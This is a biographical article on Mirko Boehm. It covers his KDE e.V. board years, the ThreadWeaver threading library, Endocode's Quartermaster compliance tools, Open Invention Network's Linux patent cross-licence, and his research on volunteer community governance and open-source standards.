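# Mirko Boehm: from KDE developer to policy work at Linux Foundation Europe

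## What did Mirko Boehm do in the KDE project?

Mirko Boehm is a German open-source developer, entrepreneur and researcher. He began contributing to KDE, a free desktop for Linux, in 1997 and sat on the board of its association from 1999 to 2006. He worked for the software company KDAB from 2005 to 2011. After that he taught and did research at the Technical University of Berlin, represented the patent organisation Open Invention Network in Europe, and founded the Berlin consultancy Endocode. He then spent three years as an engineering manager on a car-software project. He joined Linux Foundation Europe in June 2023 as senior director for community development.

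### Open source, KDE and its association

Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone run it for any purpose, study how it works, change it, and pass on copies with or without the changes. The developers keep their copyright. KDE's contributors mostly call it free software, where "free" refers to freedom, not price.

Because anyone may build on the code, several groups often handle a program before it reaches a user. The project that develops a piece of software is "upstream", and those who build it into their own products or services are "downstream". KDE is downstream of Qt, the toolkit that supplies the windows, buttons and other parts of its programs. It is upstream of Linux distributions such as Debian, which package KDE's software for their users.

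The German programmer Matthias Ettrich started KDE in 1996. Linux was powerful but offered little to non-specialists. In Pintscher's *20 Years of KDE* (2016), a collection of essays by contributors, Boehm recalls that the usual graphical environment, FVWM, had little visual charm and no usability. KDE set out to build a complete desktop and applications for it, and released its first stable version in 1998. Since 2009, "KDE" has officially meant the community rather than the desktop it makes.

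Volunteers can write code without a legal entity, but hiring a conference hotel without one is harder. Matthias Kalle Dalheimer organised the first KDE meeting in 1997 on a budget of 14,000 German marks. He told Claudiar (2012), in *15 years of KDE e.V.*, that he had carried the whole risk himself and did not want to do so again. Ettrich gives another reason for forming a legal entity in the same article. Trolltech, the company that owned Qt, published the source code under terms that fell short of the usual definitions of free software, and critics feared that it could change those terms and ruin KDE. Trolltech's chief executive suggested a foundation that could release Qt under a new licence if that happened, but KDE could join it only as a legal entity.

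The founders met in Ettrich's student flat in Tübingen on 26 November 1997 and set up KDE e.V. (*eingetragener Verein*, or registered association). German law required seven founding members in one place, so they brought in friends and partners to reach that number. The association accepts donations, signs contracts and owns the trademarks on the KDE name and logo, but leaves technical decisions to the developers. Looking back in Jospoortvliet's *15 years of KDE e.V.* (2012), Boehm thought this arrangement made KDE special because no single company or sponsor could influence where the software went.

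### From programming exercises to the board

Boehm came to KDE through the programming classes he had to take at university. In a 2012 interview, he said he did not feel like finishing exercises only to throw them away. He told Perlow (2023), in *An Interview with Mirko Boehm*, that he asked his tutors whether he could work on KDE instead and that, to his surprise, they accepted. In the 2012 interview he dated this to "96 or 97"; later accounts give 1997. The author's note in O'Reilly's *Contributors* describes him as a business graduate of Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, and he has said he learned programming more or less on KDE.

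There were about two dozen KDE developers then. Boehm first met many of them in 1998 at LinuxTag, a Linux event in Kaiserslautern, where they slept on the floor of the university's lecture halls. When someone asked if he wanted to join KDE e.V., he wondered why a free-software community would need a registered organisation. The argument about donations and trademarks convinced him. His code from these years went into KDE's core library, its mail and calendar programs, and various applications.

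In 1999 Martin Konold, one of the association's founders, asked him to stand for the board, mostly because Boehm was good at getting things done and helping others organise their work. KDE's history slides in Schumacher (2008), in *KDE e.V.*, list him on the boards of 1999, 2002 and 2005, and Riddell (2006), in *2006 Meeting Notes*, records his departure on 25 September 2006, after seven years.

His exact offices are harder to establish because, by custom, the members elected a board, which then divided the offices among its members. He was treasurer in 2002 and again in 2005, and in July 2006 he signed KDE e.V.'s *e.V. quarterly report* (2006) as vice president and treasurer. He was also president at some point, according to his author's note in Pintscher's collection, which gives no year.

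The association nearly failed during his term. After the technology bubble burst, people who had worked on free software full time moved on to other things, and so many active members went missing that KDE e.V. was "in limbo", as its later president Cornelius Schumacher writes in Pintscher's collection. In 2002 Boehm invited the members and most of the core developers to a general assembly at the university of the German armed forces in Hamburg, to elect an active board, change the statutes to deal with members who had stopped taking part, and prepare for charitable status. The assembly elected a new board that still included Boehm, but the rest took two more years to carry out.

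KDE's *Mirko Boehm*, a conference biography, goes further and calls him the author of the association's statutes. That could be true only of the second version, since Ettrich and Schumacher both credit Konold with the original text of 1997. The statutes that replaced it, KDE e.V.'s *Articles of Association*, date from an assembly at Nové Hrady in the Czech Republic on 22 August 2003. Boehm was on the board at the time, and in his essay he names rewriting the rules as one of the two main tasks he found there in 1999. The 2003 text carries no author's name, so it is hard to tell how much of the wording is his. He later used its rules on who may join and vote as material for his research.

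The other task was to obtain charitable status for the association. German tax law recognises a fixed list of charitable purposes, which did not include free software, so the association described its purpose in terms that were on the list. Its 2003 statutes use the terms education, science and research. The board finally reported success at the 2006 assembly, where Boehm stepped down, and from then on German donors could deduct their gifts from tax. This omission from the list still irritated Boehm in 2016, when he suggested that legislators add free software to it.

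According to *2005 Meeting Notes* (Riddell, 2005), the association had about 51,000 euros in August 2005, and its treasurer thought that spending the money sensibly was a more pressing problem than raising more. The statutes allowed so few uses for it that he recommended rethinking the association's scope. He also had to explain that approval for "up to 1,500 euros" did not entitle anybody to the full amount, since members had to provide proof of what they had spent.

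At that assembly Boehm stood for one more year so that the whole board would not change at once. He won the last of the four seats with 42 votes. The members also voted to add technical guidance to the association's tasks, which is in tension with its principle of leaving technical direction alone. A year later the new technical working group reported that its planning of the next major release had stopped for lack of ideas, and the members voted to rewrite the group's charter and find new people for it.

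### The Berlin summit

Boehm's largest conference was the 2011 Desktop Summit in Berlin, five years after he left the board. It brought together Akademy, KDE's yearly meeting, and GUADEC, the yearly meeting of GNOME, the other big free desktop project. Sealne (2010), in *Desktop Summit 2011 Announced*, named Boehm, Claudia Rauch of KDE e.V., and Caspar Clemens Mierau of Ubuntu and the Berlin hackerspace c-base as the local team. In October 2010, KDE e.V.'s *Desktop Summit 2011 from 6 to 12 August in Berlin* (2010) listed Boehm as spokesman, with a contact address at KDAB. By the time of the event, KDE's *Toasters and Pants* (2011) called him head of the organising team.

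The organisers of the Berlin event had expected more than 1,000 contributors, but nearly 800 people came, according to *Wrap Up* (Kallecarl, 2011). The organisers, mostly volunteers, had prepared for almost a year, and more than 50 volunteers helped during the week, which included 85 informal working sessions after the talks. The conference biography credits Boehm with organising two Akademies. One was Berlin, but it is unclear which the other was, since the Hamburg assembly of 2002 took place before KDE began using the name.

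### ThreadWeaver

Boehm's best-documented piece of code is ThreadWeaver, a library that helps programmers write programs that do several things at once. A thread is a sequence of steps that a processor carries out in order. A program with only one thread must finish reading a large file before it can react to a mouse click. A program with several threads can do both at the same time, but the programmer has to start each thread, give it work, and make sure that it doesn't use data before another thread has finished preparing it. ThreadWeaver handles much of this work, in which mistakes are easy to make and hard to find.

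The programmer first divides the work into jobs. A job is a task that one thread can carry out from start to finish, such as reading one file. If a job needs the result of another, the programmer declares a dependency between them. The jobs then go into a queue. ThreadWeaver keeps a pool of worker threads, and an idle worker takes the next job in the queue that is ready to start, runs it, and returns for another. If no job is ready, the worker waits.

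Boehm introduced "queue policies" in version 0.6 and explained them in *ThreadWeaver 0.6*, a post on KDE's blog site that he signed as Mirko (2006). A policy is a rule that the programmer attaches to a job to control when it can start. Dependencies are policies that hold a job back until the jobs it relies on have finished. Resource restrictions are policies that limit how many of the jobs sharing a restriction can run at the same time. Boehm's example was the hard drive, which reads faster when it can read whole files in one go, so many jobs reading at once may slow everything down.

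An image viewer might have to show four photographs, A to D. (KDE's documentation for the library included a small demonstration viewer like this.) Each photograph needs one job to load the file and another to scale the picture to fit the screen, so there are eight jobs. Four dependencies make each scaling job wait for its loading job, and one restriction lets only two loading jobs run at once. In this example, every job takes one second and there are four workers, each with its own processor core.

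| Second | Loading | Scaling | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | none | loading of C and D (limit of two); all scaling (no picture yet) |
| 2 | C, D | A, B | scaling of C and D (no picture yet) |
| 3 | none | C, D | nothing |

The viewer finishes in three seconds, while a single thread would need eight. Without the restriction it could in theory finish in two, with all four files loading in the first second, but only if the drive could read four files at once as quickly as two. If the user is looking at photograph C, the programmer can give C's jobs a higher priority, and the workers will load it first. Priority affects only the order in which queued jobs start, not how fast they run.

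In exchange, the programmer gives up direct control. ThreadWeaver determines which thread runs a job and when, and the programmer has to describe the work completely beforehand. If the viewer's author forgets a dependency, a worker may well start scaling a picture that hasn't loaded yet. But the code stays simple as the rules change, because the class that loads a picture contains nothing about limits or dependencies. Someone can change the limit from two to three, or apply it to quite different jobs that also use the drive, without touching that class. Boehm summed up the idea as "scheduling vs. programmed concurrency" in his slides for KDE's 2013 conference, *ThreadWeaver in KDE Frameworks 5* (Boehm, 2013).

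Boehm and Till Adam, another KDE developer, also wrote a chapter of *Beautiful Architecture* that uses the library as an example of how a volunteer project designs software. O'Reilly's *When the Bazaar Sets Out to Build Cathedrals* describes how the KDE community shaped ThreadWeaver and Akonadi, KDE's storage service for mail, contacts and calendars. A reader's summary, *Thoughts on Beautiful Architecture ch. 12* (2009), highlights the maxim that those who do the work decide. It also notes Adam and Boehm's view that people are a project's scarcest resource, and that code should be accepted only if it is good and somebody maintains it.

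Around 2013 KDE was splitting its large common library into smaller ones, the KDE Frameworks, which other developers could use separately. Boehm reworked ThreadWeaver for their first release, which KDE numbered 5 because it followed the KDE 4 libraries. In the abstract of his conference talk, *ThreadWeaver in KDE Frameworks* (Boehm, 2013), he described the library as refactored, extensively tested and benchmarked, with few changes to the way programmers used it. The most useful change was probably that jobs now came with shared pointers, which delete a job from memory automatically once no part of the program needs it. Programmers could also turn a short function directly into a job and set up their own queues alongside the one for the whole program. Boehm also removed an older set of helper classes.

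KDE still ships ThreadWeaver in 2026 as part of the KDE Frameworks, which are released monthly. KDE (2026) announced version 6.29.0 of the Frameworks on 14 August. Debian has packaged ThreadWeaver 6.28.0, and openports.pl's *The devel/kf6/threadweaver port*, a listing for OpenBSD, has reached 6.32.0, which at one release a month would date from about November. The library runs on Linux, FreeBSD, macOS, Windows and Android. KDE's *ThreadWeaver* (2014) documentation listed Boehm as author and maintainer, but KDE's current *ThreadWeaver* page lists the maintainer as "The KDE Community".

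## What did Boehm do at Endocode and the Open Invention Network?

Boehm joined KDAB, a company that specialises in Qt, in 2005, while he was still on the board of KDE e.V. KDAB's founder, Matthias Kalle Dalheimer, had organised KDE's first meeting. He started the company to be his own boss, according to KDAB's *Welcome Keynote*. Boehm began as a Qt developer, became managing director, and left in June 2011.

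By early 2013 he was doing research at TU Berlin, representing the Open Invention Network (OIN) in Europe, and running his own consultancy, Agile Workers Software. According to his biography for FOSDEM, a yearly open-source conference in Brussels, the consultancy advised companies on working with free-software communities and switching to free software. His talk there was about the dangers patents pose to people who write software for phones and other devices.

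### Endocode and MBition

A May 2014 biography for the re:publica conference describes Boehm as the founding partner and chief executive of Endocode, which his FOSDEM biography does not mention. Endocode was probably founded in 2013, the year given in *endocode*, its profile in the Startbase business directory. That year is consistent with both biographies, but Startbase's own analysts compiled the profile and Endocode had not claimed it.

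Endocode was an employee-owned German stock corporation (*Aktiengesellschaft*). A biography published by KDE in 2016 describes its business as IT services with a focus on open source. Boehm advised start-ups and larger companies on difficult software projects, the use of open-source products and methods, strategy, and intellectual property.

Startbase lists Boehm on Endocode's management board from 2013 to 2019, at first with Karl Beecher and Christopher Kühl and later with Thomas Fricke. He was still chief executive in 2018, according to KDE. By October 2019 his title was director of open source governance and compliance, so he seems to have stopped running the company before he left it. Endocode announced in an undated notice on its website that it had become part of Hoverture. The same page lists the company's work as including build processes, compliance tools and Kubernetes, a system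 for running programs across many computers.

After Endocode, Boehm moved into the car industry. A 2021 conference biography lists him as open source ambassador at MBition, a subsidiary of Mercedes-Benz, which then belonged to Daimler. MBition makes the software for the cars' entertainment systems and instrument displays. Boehm told Perlow in June 2023 that he had spent three years as an engineering manager in a "massive automotive software project", which means he started around 2020.

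toscalix's *Open Source coordination*, an account by a former manager at MBition, describes the company's efforts from 2019 to become a contributor to open source rather than just a user of it. MBition built relations with KDE, among others, and hired specialists in areas such as licence compliance. Boehm had experience of both, though the account names none of the people hired.

### Quartermaster

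Most of Endocode's publications on licence compliance concern Quartermaster, a set of tools it began developing in 2017. Software products often contain open-source components, and each component's licence sets conditions, such as including a copyright notice or offering the source code. A company that ignores these conditions risks a lawsuit from the copyright holders. To comply, it first has to know which components are in the products it ships.

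Quartermaster collects this information during the build, the process that turns source code into a finished program. The timing matters because a repository usually contains more than the product. For example, a video player's repository might include a testing tool that has a different licence and is never shipped. A scanner that reads every file would report both licences. Quartermaster records which files went into the player, so it can leave the tool out.

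Van der Burg, McIntosh and colleagues (2014) had already traced the requests that build programs made to the operating system, and tried the method on seven open-source systems. They called the result a "Concrete Build Dependency Graph". Fricke's *Quartermaster Open Source Compliance Tooling* (2018) also uses the term.

A developer starts the build as usual. Quartermaster's additions to the build tools report each step to a master process, which links every finished file to the source files and other components used to make it. When the build is complete, the master runs analysis tools such as ScanCode, which searches the source files for licence texts. Finally, according to Quartermaster's documentation, the master runs "reporters" that write up the results. They can produce a web page or a file in SPDX, a standard format for listing a program's contents and licences.

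The worked example in Quartermaster's early prototype, *qmstr-prototype*, is bash, a widely used command-line program. The tool correctly reported versions of the GNU General Public License, but it also reported "NONE", apparently for files whose licence it could not recognise. It could not yet handle source files generated during the build.

Even with a complete graph, the vendor must choose the licence for the product as a whole. Quartermaster can list the licences of all the product's parts, but Fricke points out that nobody can deduce the vendor's choice from them. Once the vendor has chosen a licence, software can check whether the parts' licences allow it. Fricke also wanted to keep facts, such as who wrote a file, separate from judgements, such as whether a company's lawyers approve of it. The facts belong upstream, where every user can find them, while each company keeps its own judgements.

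Endocode released version 0.1 of Quartermaster in April 2018 and version 0.2 in July, with support from Siemens and Google. All the code was open source, and the company earned money from support, training, consulting and custom development. Fricke hoped that the project would eventually move to a neutral organisation, and tentatively suggested the Linux Foundation.

In October 2019 Boehm presented a feature for companies that receive software from a supplier. The supplier sends a manifest, which is a list in SPDX format of the files in the package, with their licences and rights holders. As described by Boehm (2019), in *License Compliance Validation of Software Deliveries Using the Quartermaster Toolchain*, the recipient's copy of Quartermaster then checks three things:

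- The files in the package match those in the manifest.
- The package contains no files that are missing from the manifest.
- The manifest gives complete information about licences and rights holders.

If someone adds a library to the package after the supplier has written the manifest, the second check will catch it. But if a complete manifest lists the wrong licence for a file, these checks alone will probably not reveal the error.

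Endocode also took Quartermaster into FASTEN, an EU-funded project to develop tools for analysing how software packages depend on one another. FASTEN worked with call graphs, which show how the functions in a program use one another. A call graph is more detailed than a list of packages, since a program may include a large library and use only one function from it. Endocode's task was to add licence information to the graphs.

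FASTEN's *License detection* (2022) records that the developers first had Quartermaster build Java projects, scan them for licences and send the results back to FASTEN. They abandoned this approach because Quartermaster processed a whole project as one batch, while FASTEN handled a continuous stream of data, and because another part of FASTEN already produced the call graphs. They replaced Quartermaster with a simpler plugin that only ran a licence scanner. A second plugin added the findings to the call graph for the files in FASTEN's database, so FASTEN still linked licences to the code in use.

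### The patent cross-licence

Quartermaster deals with copyright. Patents are a different problem, because an open-source licence can only grant permission on behalf of the people who give it. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, even if they came up with it independently and wrote all their own code. Lawyers say a patent "reads on" a program if the program does everything described in one of the patent's claims.

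OIN has tried to reduce this risk since 2005. It buys patents and runs a cross-licence, an agreement in which each member lets all the others use its patents within a defined field. Its funding members are Google, IBM with its subsidiary Red Hat, NEC, Philips, Sony, SUSE and Toyota. Google joined this group in 2013, the first company to do so since NEC in 2006. Fortune's *Google to co-head open source patent defense alliance* (2013) estimated from other companies' financial filings that joining the group cost at least $20 million. Ordinary members paid nothing until 2026.

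Under Open Invention Network's current *OIN 2.0 License Agreement*, a company that signs receives a free licence to OIN's own patents for all its products and services. In return, it gives the other members a free licence to its patents, but only for the "Linux System". It also confirms that it has no patent claim pending against anyone over that software. If it later sues another member over the Linux System, it loses its licence to OIN's patents, and the other member keeps the licence it has already received.

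The agreement's scope therefore depends on the meaning of "Linux System", which Open Invention Network's *Linux System* (2024) defines by a long list of software packages. The licence covers a listed package only if it is open source and is distributed with the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) or for use with it.

The list refers to particular releases, so it needs regular updates. If a package's recognised maintainer publishes a new version, the licence covers bug fixes and improvements to security and speed, but not new functions. If another company modifies the package, the licence does not cover that company's additions.

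Suppose a printer manufacturer and a carmaker are both members in good standing under the current agreement. The printer manufacturer has a patent on a method of compressing log files, the records a computer keeps of its own activity. The carmaker's vehicles run Linux with two packages that use this method, only one of which is on OIN's list.

The carmaker has a licence for the first package and owes nothing. If the printer manufacturer sued anyway, the carmaker could cite the licence in its defence, and the printer manufacturer would lose its access to OIN's patents. The carmaker has no licence for the second package, so the printer manufacturer can demand payment or sue and still keep its access to OIN's patents, even though the patent, the method and the two companies are the same.

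OIN may then decide to add the second package, but it has to give members at least 60 days' notice. Once the change takes effect, the carmaker has a licence for that package too, and the printer manufacturer gives up its claims over copies that the carmaker has already distributed. The printer manufacturer can avoid this by limiting its participation, which takes effect 30 days after it notifies OIN. The old definition then continues to apply to it, but its licence to OIN's patents covers only products it was already making and selling.

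### Boehm's post and the growth of the list

Boehm was OIN's director for the Linux System definition by 2016 and still was in October 2019. The 2016 biography says he was responsible for the technical scope of the agreements. He had to understand what thousands of packages did, and a change to the list of packages could alter the legal position of every member that used one of them.

He probably did not have the final say on which packages were included. Open Invention Network's *Linux System Definition Table 14 Nomination Process* describes the current procedure, in which members, communities and possible future members nominate packages on a standard spreadsheet. For the previous update, Open Invention Network asked them for a short description of each package and its exact version, licence, home page and download address. The director's team checks that the entries are correct. A package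 has to be open source, run on Linux, contain working code rather than just a specification, and be important to a community or an industry.

A technical committee then tries to reach consensus on the nominations, with advice from a council of outside technologists. The committee consists of technical representatives of the funding members. The same companies form the board, which makes the final decision. Andrew Savory now holds Boehm's former post.

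OIN publishes its updates as numbered tables. The dates below are when OIN fixed the package versions, except Table 13's, which is its publication date.

| Table | Date | Size | Boehm's role at OIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 8 November 2005 | not stated | none known |
| 3 | 1 May 2012 | about 700 added | not clear |
| 4 to 7 | October 2012 to June 2015 | not stated | European representative by early 2013 |
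| 8 | 13 July 2017 | not stated | director |
| 9 | 17 January 2019 | not stated | director |
| 10 | 22 December 2020 | 3,393 in total | not clear; he had left by 2021 |
| 11 | 31 March 2022 | 337 added, 3,730 in total | had left |
| 12 | 26 August 2024 | roughly 700 added | had left |
| 13 | 27 January 2026 | more than 650 added, more than 5,100 in total | had left |

The total for Table 11 comes from Open Invention Network, and subtracting the 337 new packages gives the total for Table 10. The latest total is in Open Invention Network's *Software Heritage Preservation*, and subtracting the other two updates gives the figure for Table 12. The list has also moved beyond Linux itself. According to The Fast Mode's *Open Invention Network (OIN) Expands Linux Patent Protection*, Table 11 added Microsoft's .NET, the app toolkit Flutter, and SPDX, the format that Quartermaster uses for its manifests.

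### Carve-outs and outsiders

Some of the software on the list is only partly protected, because the definition excludes functions for recording television and playing DVDs, as well as most codecs, the components that compress and decompress sound and images. A separate table lists the covered formats, such as PNG pictures and FLAC audio.

Sony and Philips, two of the companies that fund OIN, also have their own exclusions. Licences to and from them leave out Blu-ray, wireless networking, cameras, digital displays, user interfaces and several other fields. Philips also excludes virtualization, which lets one computer behave like several. When OIN added about 700 packages, apparently those of Table 3, InfoWorld welcomed the expansion but warned that the two companies were reserving the right to sue Linux developers in these areas. The user interface exclusion is particularly broad. It includes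 how applications look and how people interact with them, which make up much of a desktop like KDE.

These exclusions are mutual, so Sony and Philips receive no licence from other members in the same fields. This makes the arrangement more even between the companies, but it does little for a small developer who has no patents to use in return.

AI has been another gap. The 2024 update left it out, as the headline of Hi-Network's *OIN expands Linux patent protection yet again (but not to AI)* points out. The list did cover some AI-related software, since Table 11 had already included ONNX, a format for exchanging machine-learning models.

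The cross-licence also cannot bind a patent holder that never signs it. This matters most with patent assertion entities, which make money by demanding payment for patents rather than by selling products. They have little reason to join because they have no products that need a licence.

The Open Invention Network (OIN) responds by enlarging its network and helping members defend themselves. In *OIN 2.0 signals the biggest shift in open source patent defense* (2026), OIN argues that the new agreement makes attacks harder by binding more participants in more countries. OIN also has staff who help members against patent assertion entities, according to its *Leadership Team*. A larger network leaves fewer patents with outsiders, and members' patents stay subject to the agreement when they sell them. But neither measure gives anyone a licence to a patent that an outsider already owns.

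Under the new agreement, existing members keep their free coverage for the first twelve tables but have to sign again to get Table 13 and later updates. Small businesses and individuals still pay nothing, while larger companies pay an annual fee based on their revenue. Open Invention Network (2026) said at the launch that more than 100 organisations, out of more than 4,000 members, had committed to the new terms, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. A package in Table 13 therefore started with licences from far fewer companies than one added to the list in Boehm's time.

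## What did Boehm's research find about open-source communities and their economics?

Alongside his work at Endocode and OIN, Boehm taught and did research under Knut Blind at TU Berlin's chair of innovation economics, which offers courses on patents, technical standards and the economics of new technology. His usual title is visiting lecturer, although it is visiting professor in his 2014 re:publica biography.

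TU Berlin's *Lehrangebot Wintersemester*, the course list for winter 2021/22, includes a seminar on open source and intellectual property under Boehm's name. The chair had offered a seminar with almost the same title in winter 2013/14, according to Freitagsrunde's *Innovationsökonomie*, a copy of the catalogue that names no lecturer. It consisted of a lecture every Monday morning and student presentations in the afternoon. Students learned why people contribute to open-source projects, where open development conflicts with patents, and how a company can plan its cooperation with such projects.

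Boehm also has a doctorate in innovation economics, according to his 2025 biography for FOSS Backstage, a conference on open-source communities, and his biography for ETSI, a European standards body. Neither biography gives the thesis title, year or university. Web searches in English and German found no record of the thesis, so its exact subject is unknown.

### Sixteen interviews in three communities

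Boehm's most detailed study of communities is *The emergence of governance norms in volunteer-driven open source communities* (2019). Governance norms are the written and unwritten rules by which a community makes decisions, settles conflicts and treats its contributors. He had spoken on the subject at a KDE conference in 2016.

Boehm interviewed 16 long-standing contributors to KDE, the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) and the German-language Wikipedia, including its support association, Wikimedia Deutschland. All had founded their communities or risen to leading positions, and together they had more than 200 years of experience in such roles. He asked first about their own convictions, then about the community, and finally about its conflicts.

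KDE writes software, FSFE campaigns for software freedom, and Wikipedia's authors write an encyclopaedia, but all three communities depend mainly on volunteers. Boehm chose them on the hypothesis that relying on volunteers affects a community's rules more than what it produces does. The interviews revealed much the same problems in all three, but he had no company-led community to compare them with. All three also work with a German registered association, so some of the similarities may come from that legal form.

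Boehm divides a community's growth into three stages. He defines them by how people coordinate, so the sizes are only typical.

| Stage | Size | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | a few people | They settle matters among themselves as they come up |
| Medium | 20 to 50 active contributors | They debate until they reach a broad consensus |
| Late | often more than 100 | They set up working groups, delegate tasks and hold competitive elections |

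The communities took two to four years to move from the first stage to the second. Several interviewees noticed the change when they realised they no longer knew every contributor personally. KDE's core developers moved some discussions to private mailing lists, which one interviewee thought conflicted with the project's commitment to openness.

By the third stage, board seats bring prestige, and members spend more time discussing the community itself. But most of their rules still date from when the group was small.

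### Decisions that nobody has to follow

Volunteers in these communities expect to make decisions about the work they do. A majority that outvotes them cannot make them carry out its decision, and they lose nothing by ignoring it, so the communities try to reach consensus.

This works well for code because a few people who know the subject can usually agree, and anyone can undo a change that turns out badly. If two KDE contributors could not agree on which text editor to ship, KDE would ship both.

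Seeking consensus works less well for decisions that affect everyone and are hard to reverse, such as hiring a director or changing the community's mission. In these cases, it gives each participant something close to a veto. A person who dislikes a proposal can keep raising new points until everyone else is exhausted, and the others cannot easily tell whether the points are serious. Boehm also noticed that people thought about the consequences of a decision but rarely about the consequences of not making one, which is the same as choosing to leave things as they are.

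He sees a basic contradiction in the communities' wish to leave authority with individual contributors, because keeping it there requires binding decisions and some means of enforcing them. KDE had very little of either. Its community working group could moderate a conflict but not impose a penalty. The only sanction was to suspend someone's accounts, which also shut that person out of the discussion where they might have defended themselves. KDE rarely did this, and it was sometimes slow to deal with abusive behaviour.

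### The FSFE code of conduct

Boehm opens the paper with a dispute at FSFE. In May 2016 FSFE's coordinators learned of a plan for a code of conduct. They approved a draft after small changes and sent it to the core team, which was to decide in June. A few people objected to the wording, and the process stopped.

In October the same people received almost the same text again. This time they wrote more than 200 emails in two weeks. Some argued that FSFE did not need a code of conduct, and others feared that it would be used to silence unwelcome opinions. Most participants seem to have been in favour, but they still could not reach a decision. FSFE adopted the code without substantial changes in October 2017, 17 months after the coordinators had first heard of it.

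FSFE's usual procedure helps explain the delay. A member of the team raises an issue on its mailing list and, after some discussion, submits a proposal to a separate list for decisions. The proposal passes if nobody objects. If someone objects, the proposal goes back for more discussion, and in theory this can happen any number of times. When the team cannot agree, the president may drop the proposal or force a decision, but forcing one may discourage the volunteers who opposed it.

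Boehm suggests setting a time limit for a debate in advance and holding a vote if there is no consensus by the deadline. With a limit of four weeks, for example, FSFE could have voted on the code in the summer of 2016. The code's opponents could still have argued against it and appealed afterwards, but they could not have stopped it just by prolonging the discussion. He also suggests appointing a "debate manager", a volunteer who guides a discussion to a conclusion. KDE had tried this with good results.

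It is hard to know whether a quick vote would have served FSFE better. FSFE depends on volunteers, and some of those who feared for their freedom to speak might have left if they had lost the vote.

### Unwritten rules and newcomers

Boehm found that the people who develop a community's rules often think the rules are unnecessary at the time, as does everyone else. They write little down, and later only the early members know how things really work. One early member told him, "I set the rules once, I can do it again."

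Newcomers can contribute easily. KDE gives new developers access to almost all of its code, since anyone can reverse a mistake. Gaining influence is much harder, because early contributors keep their standing for years and may hold on to leading positions. Programmers in these communities also earn more respect than designers, documentation writers or people who organise events. Board members gradually lose the respect that got them elected, because they have less time for the product.

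In May 2017, FSFE had only 27 full members, known collectively as the general assembly, and about a third of them had not been active in the previous six months. The assembly controlled the budget and its decisions could not be appealed, while the larger team did most of the daily work.

Wikipedia's authors had better procedures for resolving conflicts. They could go first to a mediation committee and then to an elected arbitration board, whose decisions were binding. But the authors had little to do with Wikimedia Deutschland, which had about 85 employees in 2016, and some did not consider it part of their community.

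Boehm recommends that communities write explicit rules for decisions, conflicts and appeals before they urgently need them, and review those rules regularly. Every decision should be open to appeal, with a vote of the whole community as the last resort. FSFE's founders designed their organisation carefully, but it developed much the same problems as KDE because nobody kept the design up to date. The formal rules are meant to protect contributors' freedom to decide about their own work.

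### How far the findings reach

Boehm writes that his findings cannot be generalised because they reflect the experience of his interviewees and his own interpretation. He also left out external causes, such as the rapid growth of open source and a possible decline in volunteering.

The choice of interviewees is also a problem. The paper focuses mainly on newcomers' struggle to gain influence, but all 16 interviewees had gained it. People who had tried and given up might have described different obstacles, or said they left because they found a job.

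Boehm was also writing about organisations he had helped to run. He had served on KDE e.V.'s board, and he says in a footnote that he drafted the association's 2003 statutes, which replaced the 1997 originals. According to KDE, he was a "fellowship representative" in FSFE's general assembly. The fellows were supporters who contributed money, and from 2009 to 2018 they elected two representatives.

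These roles probably helped him reach people and know what to ask. They also give him a personal stake in two of his conclusions. He rates KDE e.V. as the most accountable of the three organisations because active contributors can join and elect the board, and these rules are in the statutes he drafted. He also finds that FSFE became less accountable in 2018, partly because it abolished the seats for fellows, one of which he had held. His criticism of KDE's endless debates is more credible, since he had much less reason to exaggerate.

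Later studies have examined many more projects, using written rules instead of interviews. In *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (2025), Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues collected governance files from 637 projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. They compared the first version of each file with the latest. In 358 projects both versions were from the same day, so they could measure change in at most the other 279.

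In these projects, the average number of kinds of role rose from 3.46 to 3.95, and the average number of kinds of action rose from 3.86 to 4.46. Later files are longer, which explains part of the increase. When the researchers compared equal numbers of statements, the increases were less than half as large. Projects mostly added rules and seldom replaced them, much as Boehm had observed at KDE. Permissions outnumbered prohibitions by about 40 to 1, which fits his point that volunteer communities have few means of enforcement.

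In *Governance in Practice*, Oliveira, Conte and colleagues (2026) searched 8,000 popular GitHub projects and found usable governance files in only 54. This seems to support Boehm's view that communities leave their rules unwritten, but the number of projects with written rules is certainly higher. The researchers looked only for files with "governance" in their names, so they would have missed rules published on a website or in an association's statutes.

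Written rules in the 54 projects were also sometimes unclear. The same job title often involved different duties in different projects, and some files did not explain how to get a position or how to vote. Maintainers, who look after a project's code, often also had to review changes, set the project's direction and look after the community. The rules therefore gave a lot of power to people who were supposed to share it. A community that followed Boehm's advice and wrote everything down could still depend on a few overworked people.

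Both teams studied written rules, which may differ from what people do. Neither tested whether projects with explicit rules attract or keep more contributors, so Boehm's main recommendation remains plausible but unproven. The nearest thing to a test is an earlier study that Oliveira and colleagues cite, but it covers only one project, data.table, whose decision-making changed when it rewrote its governance file.

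### Open source and technical standards

Boehm did his economic research for the European Commission under the German spelling of his name, Böhm. The first study was the Joint Research Centre's *The Relationship Between Open Source Software and Standard Setting* (2019). The centre's catalogue lists only Nikolaus Thumm, but the economics database EconPapers credits it to Blind and Bohm.

The study is about a conflict between patents and open-source licences. A technical standard, such as one for mobile phones, may require a method that someone has patented. The owners of such patents usually promise to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, which can include a fee for every copy. Such a fee is difficult for an open-source project, whose developers do not know how many copies there are and have no income from them.

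Blind and Boehm worked on the study from January 2018 to April 2019, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Study on the Interaction between Open Source Software and FRAND licensing*. They used 20 case studies, a survey, an expert workshop and a review of earlier research. They compared how standards bodies and open-source communities govern themselves and handle intellectual property, and made recommendations to both groups and to policy-makers.

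The European Commission described Boehm as representing OIN in this work, so he was an interested party as well as a researcher. O’Riordan (2026) acknowledges that much of his analysis in *FRAND, Standard Essential Patents, and Open Source Software* comes from the study.

Boehm returned to the subject with Davis Eisape in *Standard setting organizations and open source communities* (2021), which treats the two kinds of organisation as different routes to a similar result. Many companies can follow a specification published by a standards body or use a program written by an open-source project, and either makes their products more likely to work together.

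### What is open source worth to the EU?

The second Commission study, *The impact of Open Source Software and Hardware on technological independence* (Blind, Böhm and five colleagues, 2021), estimated what open source contributes to the EU economy. The research institute Fraunhofer ISI and OpenForum Europe, a Brussels organisation that promotes open technology, carried out the study.

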